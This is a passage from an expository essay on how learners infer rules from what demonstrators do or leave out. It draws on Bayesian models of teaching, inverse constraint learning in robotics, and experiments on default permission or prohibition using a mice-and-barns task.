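| She never found B, is hiding it, thinks it irrelevant or had to stop early | 1 | 0.50 |

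The result also depends on what the learner expected beforehand. A teacher can skip what she thinks her pupil takes for granted, so a pupil learning to cross the floor doesn't conclude that he must hold his breath because she didn't mention breathing. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.80 that the toy does B. A teacher who knows this has less need to show B, since he would still give the truth a probability of 0.80 after seeing A alone. Her omission lowers his belief in B to 0.64 after one round, and further rounds lower it only to 0.60. With α at 2, it would keep falling towards zero.

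Most parts of a real toy do nothing, which makes a teacher's omission more informative. Bonawitz and colleagues apply the equations to a toy with many parts, only a few of which work. Because working parts are rare, a learner learns more from seeing one than from seeing a part that does nothing. A helpful teacher should therefore show all the functions, and the learner should conclude that there are no others. In their experiments, preschoolers explored such a toy less after a lesson of this kind.

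### The same reasoning about words

The rational speech act model of Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, treats the choice of a word in almost the same way. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one object, r, from those in view, and she chooses a word w with probability

P(w | r) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

where |w| is the number of objects in view to which the word applies, and the sum runs over every word w′ that is true of r. She therefore tends to prefer the more specific word. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the word to the object.

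Goodman and Frank illustrate the model with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker can say either "My friend has glasses" or "My friend has a hat", and she says the first. "Glasses" is true of two faces and "hat" of one, so a speaker whose friend had both would say "glasses" one time in three. If the two faces with glasses start out equally likely, a listener who hears "glasses" gives a probability of 0.75 to the one without a hat. The numbers match those for the toy after one round because the two problems have the same structure. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the basic model as three layers of inference: a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who reasons about that listener, and a second listener who reasons about the speaker.

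Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, who placed bets about sets of three shapes. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given shape. A second group bet on which shape the speaker meant by a word they did not know, which measured how noticeable each shape was. A third group made the same bet but was told the word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets. With the second group's bets as the prior, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with the third group's bets, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted a bet of zero or everything.

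Shafto and colleagues tested their equations with a game about rectangles. Eighteen students each saw a rectangle and chose two points to help a learner locate it. The computer marked points inside the rectangle with a green circle and points outside it with a red cross. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points lay in the corners, where the model predicts they help most. Other students saw marked points and had to draw the rectangle. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with two inside points near the corners, and so treated the unmarked space beyond them as outside, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

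People seem to carry out few rounds of this reasoning. Goodman and Frank report that in most experiments participants did no better than chance on problems that needed more rounds, though about 15% of participants in one study showed signs of deeper reasoning. A learner's conclusion about the toy is therefore more likely to be near 0.75 than near certainty. Practice may help. In the rectangle game, students who had taught first showed all three effects the model predicts for learners, while those who had only learned showed two.

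### The missing premise

A learner whose teacher meets all four conditions may conclude that the toy has no other function, or none worth showing, but neither conclusion means that pressing the other buttons is forbidden. His hypotheses didn't include a prohibition, and Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis he isn't considering.

Adding the possibility that B is forbidden to the learner's list doesn't help much. Suppose he gives 0.45 to "only A", 0.45 to "A and B, both allowed" and 0.10 to "A and B, but B is forbidden", and assumes that a teacher who knew B to be forbidden would show A. After one round, his belief that B is available and allowed falls from 0.45 to 0.20. "Only A" rises to 0.65 and "forbidden" to 0.145, so "only A" is still four and a half times as probable as "forbidden". In the same way, more crossings could not show whether a purple tile was pointless or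 prohibited. Grice anticipated this. He says that when several suppositions would each make a speaker's behaviour cooperative, she conveys that one or another of them holds, and what she conveys may be as vague as the list is open-ended.

To infer that B is forbidden, the learner must also assume that the teacher is teaching the set of permitted actions. His hypotheses are then "only A is permitted" and "A and B are permitted". The arithmetic doesn't change, and the teacher's omission of B raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.75 and then to 0.83. But the learner can't use the equations to check his assumption, because they work the same way whatever the hypotheses are about.

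The learner has to judge from the occasion whether the demonstrator meant to show everything that is allowed. That premise holds when a landlady shows a new lodger which kitchen shelves are his, or when a dietitian goes through the foods a patient may eat. In both cases the demonstrator is telling the learner what he may do, and the permitted set is small enough to show in full. The premise doesn't hold for a recipe, because a cook who shows one way to make a sauce isn't taken to forbid the others. On the coloured floor, the same ten crossings would support a ban on purple if the demonstrator had begun by saying "these are the tiles you may use", but would support it very little if she had said "this is how I get across".

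Lawyers use a similar inference and argue about the same premise. Under one canon of interpretation, a text that mentions one item of an associated group excludes another that it leaves unmentioned. In *Echazabal II*, a US Supreme Court case, Mario Echazabal used this canon to challenge a federal regulation that let employers reject workers whose jobs would endanger their own health. American disability law says that an employer's standards "may include" a requirement that a worker not endanger other people in the workplace. Echazabal argued that the law, by mentioning only danger to others, ruled out rejecting workers for danger to themselves. The Court disagreed, partly because "may include" introduces an example and not a complete list.

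### Why silence about a danger may suggest that there is none

Defenders of the teaching view can reply that the objection is too weak, and that a teacher's silence is often evidence that an action isn't prohibited. A helpful teacher has special reason to mention a danger or a rule, because a pupil who doesn't know about it may get hurt or get into trouble. If the teacher had known that the other button was off limits, she would have told the pupil.

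The three hypotheses about the toy show how large this effect could be. Suppose the teacher can also show A and then warn the learner off B, for example by shaking her head. If B were forbidden, he would believe so with probability 0.10 after seeing A alone, and with certainty after also seeing the warning. She would therefore leave out the warning only about 9% of the time. When she shows A alone, his belief that B is forbidden falls from 0.10 to about 0.015, whereas it rose to 0.145 when she had no way to warn him.

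Teachers mark the limits of a concept when they are able to. In the rectangle game, after adjusting for area, 97% of the points that teachers chose outside the rectangle lay in the band nearest its edge. Ouyang and Frank asked 39 adults to teach rules about strings of characters. Overall, the adults gave nearly as many examples that broke the rule as examples that followed it. Many of the examples that broke the rule were near misses. For the rule that a string must be in square brackets, one was "[re7a8", which lacks only the closing bracket.

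In both games, however, teachers could label an example as wrong, which a demonstrator who only acts cannot do. She can't show that purple is forbidden on the coloured floor by stepping on it, because she would break the rule and seem to permit purple. Unless she can stop and point, the learner should expect her to be silent about purple whether or not it is banned. Teachers also leave out warnings that they think their pupils don't need. If the learner already gives a ban on purple a probability of 0.80, and the teacher knows this, her silence lowers it only to 0.60, by the same arithmetic as for the light he expected the toy to have. The risk of misreading silence is greatest for a stranger, whose teacher may wrongly assume that he has heard of the ban.

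What a teacher's omission implies also depends on whether permitted or forbidden actions are rarer, because it is quicker to point out the rarer kind. Bonawitz and colleagues give the same reason for showing a toy's working parts. If only three tiles in a hundred are safe, the teacher can show just those three, and a tile she leaves out is probably unsafe. If only three are dangerous, she can point those out instead, and a tile she leaves out is probably safe. A learner who doesn't know which kind is rarer can't tell from her omission alone whether to step on the purple tile.

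## The view that a costly detour reveals a prohibition

A demonstrator can give a learner evidence about a rule without meaning to teach. When the woman walks the long way around a purple tile that lies between her and the yellow one, the learner has to explain why she didn't take the shorter route. A rule against stepping on purple tiles would explain it, provided that she wants to reach the yellow tile with little effort and has noticed the direct route.

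The argument is that a competent demonstrator takes the best route open to her, so any better route she passed up was not open. This conclusion would be certain if demonstrators never made mistakes and the learner knew exactly what they were trying to minimise, but in practice it is only probable. In machine learning, constraint inference is the general task of working out which states or actions are off limits by comparing demonstrations with what an unconstrained agent would have done.

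### How much a detour should move a belief

Suppose the direct route costs the demonstrator 4 and the detour 8, in steps or any other unit. A common model of imperfect choice, which Scobee and Sastry also use, makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(−cost). The demonstrator is then most likely to take the lowest-cost route, and each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

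P(detour | purple permitted) = e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.018

P(detour | purple forbidden) = 1

The detour is therefore about 56 times as probable if purple is forbidden as if it is allowed. A learner who was 5% confident in a ban (odds of 1 to 19) should now be about 75% confident (odds of about 56 to 19). The table repeats the calculation for tiles in other places, with her route again costing 8.

| Where the avoided tile lies | Chance that she would avoid it if it were permitted | Likelihood ratio for a ban | Belief in a ban, starting from 5% |
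|---|---|---|---|
| On a route costing 4 | 0.018 | 56 | 75% |
| On another route costing 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 10% |
| On a route costing 12 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 5% |
| On no route to yellow | 1 | 1 | 5% |

An unvisited state is a situation that the demonstrator could have entered but didn't enter in any demonstration. Most unvisited states resemble the last two rows, so a learner who reasons this way does not have to copy her exact steps. He becomes suspicious only of the few unvisited states that she had a good reason to enter.

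The figure of 75% assumes a fairly careful demonstrator. Multiplying every cost by a number β before taking the exponential makes her more careful if β is above 1 and less careful if it is below 1. If β is 2, the same detour raises the learner's belief to 99%. If β is 0.5, it raises it to only 31%. If β is 0, she picks routes at random. His belief then rises to 10% by the size principle alone, because a ban leaves one route instead of two.

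Competence also includes knowing about the shorter route. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she never noticed it. The probability of a detour when purple is permitted is then at least 10%, and one detour raises the learner's belief in a prohibition to 31% instead of 75%. Ten detours raise it only to 34%, because if she hasn't noticed the direct route, she will take the detour every time.

### Every cheaper route must break a rule

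Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the argument into an algorithm for robots. It requires the learner to know what the demonstrator was minimising, how the robot can move, and where each task starts and ends. It then works as follows:

1. Take a demonstration and calculate its cost.
2. Generate many other trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, that do the same task within all the known limits and cost less.
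3. Treat each of these as a violation of some unknown constraint, since an optimal demonstrator would not have passed up a cheaper trajectory that was allowed.
4. Divide the space into cells and look for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe. Every cell in the demonstration must be safe, and every cheaper trajectory must pass through at least one unsafe cell.
5. Find the cells that have to be unsafe. If labelling a cell safe leaves no consistent way to label the others, that cell is certainly unsafe.

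A trajectory that scores better than the demonstration must break the rule somewhere, but the learner does not know where. If it passes through ten cells the demonstration did not visit, the learner knows only that at least one of them is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate trajectories that differ from the demonstration only in a short stretch or at a single point. When changing one point improves the score, the violation must be at that point.

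They illustrated the gain on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden regions, or about 33.5 million.

| Demonstrations | Possible regions left, using only the cells visited | Possible regions left, also using the cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

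The learner cannot narrow down the last three regions because they differ over two cells, at least one of which must be forbidden, and no task on this grid has a more efficient trajectory that passes through only one of them.

Chou and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a learner can be certain a state is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. To identify one state as forbidden, he has to know that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so the trajectory must enter the forbidden region at that state and leave on the next step. If movement is continuous, he can be certain only about the edge itself. Someone who watches people walk around a lawn can therefore work out that its edge is off limits, but he has to guess about the middle. He can sensibly guess that the middle is forbidden too, because forbidden areas seldom have permitted holes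 in them, but that guess relies on what he already knows about lawns and rules. In some experiments, Chou and colleagues supplied similar knowledge by favouring solutions in which neighbouring cells had the same label.

Their results show how much the method depends on competent demonstrators. From a single computer-generated path across hilly ground, the algorithm recovered the steepest permitted slope exactly. In another experiment, people in a driving simulator steered round a box and between trees. Because people don't drive optimally, the researchers treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human trajectory's cost, and they reduced their confidence to zero as the two costs converged. The resulting map had the largest errors of any in the study.

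### Removing the behaviour that never appeared

Chou and colleagues could list the constraints that fit the demonstrations, but their method did not identify the most likely one. Scobee and Sastry did this a year later, using the model of imperfect choice above. Forbidding a state rules out every trajectory that passes through it and makes all the others more probable, including the demonstrations if none of them passes through that state. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour that the learner expected but never saw.

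If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-scoring choice under this rule is always to forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, which is absurd. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time. Their algorithm calculates the share of expected trajectories that would enter each state, use each action or meet each feature, such as a type of terrain. Among those that appear in no demonstration, it forbids the one with the largest share. It then recalculates the expected trajectories under the new constraint and repeats, stopping when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but they prove that it always removes at least 63% as much expected behaviour as the best set of the same size.

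The threshold determines which omissions are treated as prohibitions. When a constraint removes a share q of the expected behaviour, the fit improves by −ln(1 − q). In the detour example, 98% of the expected crossings would use the purple tile if it were permitted, so forbidding it improves the fit by about 4. Scobee and Sastry set the threshold at 0.1 for their main results, so their method does not forbid anything found on less than about 9.5% of the expected trajectories.

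A tile on an equally good route has a share of 50% and an improvement of 0.69. After a single crossing, the algorithm would mark it as forbidden, although a learner who initially gave a ban a 5% probability should raise that to only 10%. They differ because the algorithm treats all constraints as equally likely beforehand. More demonstrations help because a demonstrator who chooses afresh each time would almost certainly use a permitted tile on an equally good route at least once in ten crossings. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, false constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew and more common as the threshold fell.

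Those simulations used a grid of 81 cells, with a start in one bottom corner and a goal in the other. The algorithm used 100 demonstrations and found forbidden states, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor. They estimated what walkers were minimising from recordings of people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three cells. The empty-floor recordings are the most persuasive part of the design because they replace an assumption about the walkers' goals with a measurement.

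### Demonstrations that somebody selected

Scobee and Sastry's method needs demonstrations with no violations. If the woman stepped on purple once by accident, the algorithm could never infer a ban on purple, however many detours she made. In an appendix, they assume that the demonstrations obey the constraints because somebody selected them. That person must be able to recognise a violation, and so already knows the rule or can see its effects. The demonstrator may not have wanted to teach, but someone has done part of a teacher's work by choosing which of her walks the learner sees.

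Selection can also mislead a learner who doesn't know about it. Suppose a demonstrator has two ways of getting past a purple tile, uses them equally often, and slips on to purple 30% of the time when she uses the first. If someone discards every recording that contains a slip, the first way appears in 41% of the remaining recordings, always without a slip. The learner will conclude that the first way is a little less popular than the second and perfectly safe. Scobee and Sastry give formulas that allow for this filtering, but a learner can use them only if he knows the recordings were filtered.

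Road traffic provides demonstrations that nobody has filtered in this way. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) used overhead recordings of drivers on an American highway. For each recorded situation, a planning program picked the best of a set of candidate trajectories by simple measures such as smoothness. If the chosen trajectory included a manoeuvre unlike any in the recordings, the researchers labelled that manoeuvre a constraint violation, and they trained a network on these labels. A planner constrained by the network collided or left the road less than 1% of the time. This is a practical success with purely incidental evidence, although the other cars in the simulation moved as recorded, whatever the planner did. The result also doesn't show whether drivers avoid a manoeuvre because it is illegal, dangerous or beyond their cars.

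### Filling in the space nobody visited

Later methods replace the grid with a neural network that can represent a forbidden region of any shape. The network has to classify states far from any demonstration, so the designers must decide how far a prohibition extends.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, borrow a technique for data in which some examples are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. Every state in a demonstration is labeled positive, meaning permitted. The algorithm then trains a robot to earn a higher reward on the task than the demonstrator did. A trajectory that succeeds has presumably entered at least one forbidden state, but most of its states may be permitted, so they all start unlabeled. The algorithm then labels as forbidden those that are further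 than a set distance from every demonstrated state. The network learns from both sets of labels, the robot looks for new ways to earn a higher reward than the demonstrator without entering the states now marked forbidden, and the cycle repeats.

The distance threshold largely determines how much space the robot loses. If it is zero, nearly every state that the demonstrations did not visit becomes forbidden. Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, and admit that it can be tricky to choose. In one test, the algorithm learned from ten demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching a target without hitting tall cylinders. It found 94.2% of the forbidden space, but only 47.6% of the space it marked was actually forbidden. The robot broke the true constraint on 0.47% of its steps, partly because it also stayed out of a lot of space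 that it was allowed to use.

Some methods need examples of bad behaviour, or have to let a robot explore until it breaks the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) describes a method that needs neither. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot's movements change its state. It then simulates small variations on the expert's actions, 24 steps at a time, and keeps those that would have earned more reward than the expert did. The score includes an estimate of the reward still to come, so a variation can't outscore the expert just by gaining reward early and ending in a state with poor prospects. The network learns to treat the variations that are kept as forbidden.

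They prove that this is sound if the expert and the model of movement are both perfect. If a better-scoring variation broke no rule, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way and scored higher, so her demonstration would not have been optimal. To see what happens when these conditions don't hold, Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations against the true constraints in five simulated walking and running tasks. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the variations broke the constraint at some point, as did 75% to 100% of the individual states in them. The remaining states did not break the constraint, but training pushed the network to treat them as forbidden too.

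In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured how well the learned forbidden region matched the true one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for the main earlier method of this kind, which also had access to unsafe examples. The comparison is better evidence about the shape of the forbidden regions than about their size, because the researchers marked the riskiest 15% of positions as forbidden in every maze.

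A further test trained the network on each kind of evidence separately. When it learned only from the better-scoring variations, it ranked states from safe to unsafe well, but its threshold was so strict that it rejected every move in the test data, even though 26% to 77% of them were permitted, depending on the task. The other kind of evidence comes from the demonstrations themselves. If a small change at some point would have improved the score and the expert did not make it, a constraint probably prevented it. A network that learned only from this evidence was too permissive in four of the five tasks. With both kinds, the share of moves that the network allowed was off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 points for the first kind alone and 23 for the second. Better-scoring routes that nobody took are therefore a good guide to where a prohibition lies, but a learner who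 relies on them alone may not find its boundary.

### A dislike that looks like a rule

All of these calculations assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants. But the woman may have walked round the purple tile because she dislikes purple. Suppose the learner gives a 5% chance to a ban and another 5% to a dislike that adds 6 to the cost of the direct route. If she dislikes purple, the direct route costs her 10 and the detour costs 8, so she would take the detour 88% of the time. After seeing the detour, the learner should give 45% to a ban, 40% to a dislike and 15% to neither. The detour is good evidence that she was avoiding purple, but it barely helps the learner tell a ban from a dislike.

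Seeing more detours of the same length separates the two explanations slowly, and would hardly separate them at all if the dislike were stronger. A longer detour helps more. If going round carried a penalty of 20, a woman with this dislike would almost always cross purple, so seeing her go round would nearly rule it out as the explanation, though not a dislike of 20 or 30. If she is someone who obeys rules, seeing her cross purple even once would be strong evidence against a ban. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) describes soft constraints, each with a penalty, and an agent that tries to keep the sum of its penalties low. Such an agent will break any rule if obeying it is burdensome enough.

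Chou and colleagues assume a known cost for this reason, and add that a constraint learned as just another penalty may not carry over to another task. The assumption solves the problem only if it is true. In one of Peng and Billard's tests, a robot arm had a speed limit of 0.58 metres per second in each direction, but the user preferred that it move vertically at no more than 0.19 metres per second. Their algorithm learned this preference as a constraint. The user would want this from his own robot, but a robot working for somebody else would be wrong to treat his preference as a rule.

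Comparing people with different tastes should help, because if they all avoid a tile, taste is less likely to be the reason. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues built an algorithm on this principle in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (May 2026). They simulated one expert who liked walking on grass and another who liked rocks, neither of whom could enter water. The algorithm received ten unlabeled walks from each expert, shuffled together. It sorted the walks into two groups, estimated what each group preferred, and then added the constraints that best explained all the walks together.

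Over 50 runs, the algorithm found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and 86.9% of the tiles it forbade were in fact forbidden. It wrongly forbade only 2.1% of the permitted tiles, but because forbidden tiles were rare, these errors made up about one in eight of its prohibitions. Shah and colleagues found false constraints on tiles that neither expert had happened to visit, and they warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will treat tiles that the experts merely disliked as forbidden.

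Allowing for two sets of tastes instead of one made little difference to how well the algorithm inferred prohibitions, and results varied much more than this between runs. With one set, it found 93.5% of the forbidden tiles, and 85.7% of the tiles it marked as forbidden were correct. The test was also weak at separating dislikes from rules, because both experts disliked water and were unable to enter it.

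A learner who doesn't know the reward can try to estimate it, but errors in the estimate affect the constraints the learner infers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations rose in all five walking and running tasks. For a simulated running robot that had to stay on one side of a line, they rose from 54 to 134 steps per thousand. A better estimate, which also matched how the reward changes from state to state, reduced violations in every task and lowered the running robot's figure to 51. However, the researchers trained this estimate on the true reward's rates of change, which a learner who doesn't know the reward would not have.

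Knowing the constraint does not reveal the reward either. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give an example with two actions, in which a rule limits the second to three quarters of all choices and the expert chooses it exactly that often. Under a standard model of imperfect choice, the second action must be worth at least 1.1 points more than the first, but it could be worth 2 points more or 200, because the rule prevents the expert from choosing it more often. They prove that some uncertainty of this kind arises whenever a constraint of this type restrains the expert, which is also when a detour is informative.

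### When several constraints fit

Even when the learner knows the reward, the demonstrations may not identify a single constraint, as the three remaining regions on Chou and colleagues' grid show. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) set out conditions under which the demonstrations would identify one. They consider constraints that separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour along a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each expert must earn the highest reward the constraint allows, and their behaviour must lie right on the boundary. With enough different experts, their behaviour determines the boundary, much as two points determine a line.

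A learner can't locate a limit by watching an expert whose task never brings her near it. Watching people do many different tasks helps, as long as the same constraint applies to all of them. For example, nobody heading for yellow would cross a purple tile in a far corner, but someone heading for the door might. Kim and colleagues still consider a unique answer unrealistic, because the learner would have to know the constraint's value everywhere, including places where no task leads. They aim instead for a constraint that works on new tasks of the same general kind as those demonstrated.

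Incompetent demonstrators increase the number of constraints that fit their behavior. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that its method, given suboptimal demonstrations, will learn other constraints under which those demonstrations would have been optimal. A driver who takes a longer road by mistake would then seem to be obeying a rule against the shorter one. The same happens when she has a good reason that the learner doesn't know about. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, note that if an expert departs from the expected route while still in safe territory, the learner will include the states she skipped in the constraint.

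### States from which failure is unavoidable

A learner who watches a perfect expert, knows the reward and has plenty of data may still be unable to identify the rule itself. Suppose one of the white tiles slopes so steeply that anyone who steps on it slides onto a purple one. No rule mentions the white tile, but a woman who must not touch purple will walk around both. Someone watching her will correctly conclude that she must avoid both tiles, but he can't tell from her routes which one the rule is about.

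A backward reachable set, or tube, contains the failure states, which the demonstrator has to avoid, and every state from which no course of action is sure to keep her out of them. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers this larger set under ideal conditions. According to Yang and Sibai, the result holds for an ideal algorithm when the demonstrator either varies her behaviour as randomly as the task and the constraint allow or carries out several tasks under the same constraint.

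Scobee and Sastry's method has the same feature built in. When it forbids a state, it also forbids every action that is certain to lead there. If that leaves another state with no permitted actions, it forbids the actions leading to that state too, and it continues until nothing changes. So a single prohibition can spread backwards over a large area.

For some purposes the larger set is more useful than the rule. Yang and Sibai use a learned constraint to train a safety filter, a program that overrides a robot's controls when they would lead to danger. The filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so the constraint must include the sloping tile as well as the purple one.

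Unlike the rule, however, the larger set depends on what the demonstrator can do. A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. A good driver is never closer than that at this speed, so a learner will mark every shorter distance as forbidden. If the learner's own car has brakes twice as strong, he needs only 20 metres, and half of the space he marked is safe for him. If his brakes are weaker and he needs 50 metres, the learned constraint will let him come within 45 metres of the wall at that speed, when he can no longer stop in time.

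## The view that a default rule settles what was never shown

Suppose the watcher's own floor has a green tile and the woman's floor had none. She never had the chance to step on green or avoid it, so neither a lesson nor a detour gives him evidence about it. He still has to decide whether to step on it, and if he waits until he knows, he is in practice treating it as forbidden.

A learner meets a finite number of rules and examples, which leave open the status of countless other actions. Philosophers call this the underdetermination problem. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) contrast it with the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass can sensibly pick either pile, since both are better than starving. A learner who wants to obey the rules can't choose arbitrarily, because one of his options may break them.

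He needs a closure rule, a default that settles the status of every action no rule or example covers. The two standard ones are natural liberty, which permits whatever is not forbidden, and residual prohibition, which forbids whatever is not permitted. English law applies the first to private citizens, who may do anything that no law forbids, and the second to public bodies, which may do only what some law authorises.

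Both rules belong to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Von Wright, cited earlier on forbearance, was its central early figure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*. In 2011 the legal scholar John Mikhail brought the two rules into moral psychology as part of a theory that people are born with a moral grammar, much as some linguists think they are born with a grammar for language.

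Olson and colleagues built both defaults into a program that keeps track of what people consider acceptable. When someone has said nothing about an act, the program searches for a statement that would let it infer that he objects. Under the permissive default, if it finds none, it concludes that he doesn't object, though a later statement from him can overturn that conclusion.

### Permitted and merely not forbidden

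Natural liberty is true by definition if "permitted" means "not forbidden", as logicians often define it. The closure rule goes further and lets a learner infer "I may do this" from "no rule I have met forbids this". That inference can be wrong because a learner seldom has the full list of what is forbidden.

Gaus and Nichols give an example from cricket. In February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie a match against Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible for the batsman to hit a six. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but it broke an unwritten rule. The row eventually involved the Australian prime minister.

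Even when the step is sound, it gives the learner less than an express permission would. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if some rule or authority expressly allows it. Suppose a landlady tells one lodger that he may use the balcony and never mentions it to another. If she later bans both, she goes back on her word to the first lodger, but for the second she only adds a rule where she had none. Gaus and Nichols draw a related distinction between a blameless liberty, where a person does nothing wrong by acting, and a claim right, which other people have a duty to respect. A learner who relies on natural liberty gets at most a blameless liberty.

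### Marky and the green barn

In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) tested which closure rule people use by teaching them small sets of rules and asking about an action the rules did not cover. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of these tasks with 80 adults and added a new version with another 40. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse taught the others the Rules of Mice. The rule book had only two rules, which covered the red and yellow barns. Mice were allowed to visit those barns in one group's book, forbidden to in another's, and required to in the new version. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible, forbidden and obligatory it was for a mouse to visit the green barn.

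| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

People who learned permissions inferred a rule of residual prohibition, under which anything not expressly permitted is forbidden. People who learned prohibitions inferred a rule of natural liberty, under which anything not expressly forbidden is permitted. Nichols and Gaus had found the same in several experiments.

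The effect of permissions was less clear in the earliest work. Gaus and Nichols report experiments with 114, 49, 188 and 93 adults. In both of the first two, people who learned prohibitions leaned towards liberty by about half a standard deviation, but the answers of people who learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In the experiment with 93 adults, the two groups differed very clearly.

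A third group in that experiment learned both permissions and prohibitions. Their answers were far from those of the group that learned only permissions, and only slightly, though significantly, different from those of the group that learned only prohibitions. Nichols and Gaus likewise found that people who learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer liberty.

### Why the kind of rule matters

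Nichols and Gaus predicted the results for permissions and prohibitions from the reasoning about teachers' omissions described earlier. Suppose a learner hears that the red and yellow barns are off limits, and thinks green is equally likely to be allowed or off limits. If green were off limits, the teacher could have listed it. By the same arithmetic as for the toy with one or two functions, she would leave it out one time in three, so the learner's belief that green is off limits should fall from 0.50 to 0.25. If she is listing permissions instead, she could have listed green if it were allowed, so his belief that it is off limits should rise to 0.75. Some participants reasoned this way, including one who assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule".

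This arithmetic depends on the teacher listing only permissions or only prohibitions. If she could say "green is allowed" just as easily as "green is off limits", she would leave green out one time in three whether or not it was allowed. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the learner's belief would not change. A teacher who has just stated one permission and one prohibition seems to be in this position, so the learner's answer about green should depend mostly on what he believed beforehand.

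The lean towards liberty after mixed rules is therefore the best sign in these experiments that people start out preferring one default. But it could also come from beliefs about teachers. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that people who know a subject tend to give novices short, relevant instructions, and that sometimes the best one is "Don't do A". If teachers are more likely to state prohibitions than permissions, the lack of a rule about green is evidence that green is allowed. For example, if a teacher would leave out a prohibition one time in three and a permission two times in three, the learner's belief that green is allowed should rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

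Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to infer that an action was allowed if it could do harm. Teachers leave out warnings they think their pupils don't need, so a pupil wouldn't take the lack of a rule about arson as permission to burn down the green barn. This can explain the finding without a separate closure rule for harmful acts, although people may have one.

### What mice must do, and what children make of it

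The ratings after obligation rules were much less decisive than the others. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer natural liberty from obligations, and participants did tend to deny that the green barn was forbidden. But their average rating for permissibility, 4.02, was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. The ratings were also spread almost as widely as a six-point scale allows, which suggests that many people answered near one end of the scale and many near the other.

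Both answers are reasonable, because an obligation can be read in two ways. Gaus and Nichols, following Mikhail, treat a requirement to do something as a prohibition on failing to do it, so the two obligations are a short list of prohibitions, and the learner should infer that everything else is permitted. But whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so the learner can also read the two rules as a list of barns that mice may visit, and a list of permissions suggests that everything else is prohibited.

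Children leaned towards the second answer. Stegall and colleagues gave a simpler version to 103 of a planned 120 children aged four to six, using "okay", "not okay" and "have to" in place of the formal terms. After hearing that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 children said it was not okay for Marky to go into the green one. After permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, which narrowly missed statistical significance. After prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so.

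For the youngest children, a general wariness about the new barn would explain the answers about as well as residual prohibition does, since wary children would answer "not okay" after every kind of lesson. Stegall and colleagues mention that young children tend to confuse what people may not do with what they cannot do. They also suggest that the adults' answers may reflect a Western emphasis on personal choice, and that adults in societies with stricter norms might answer more like the children.

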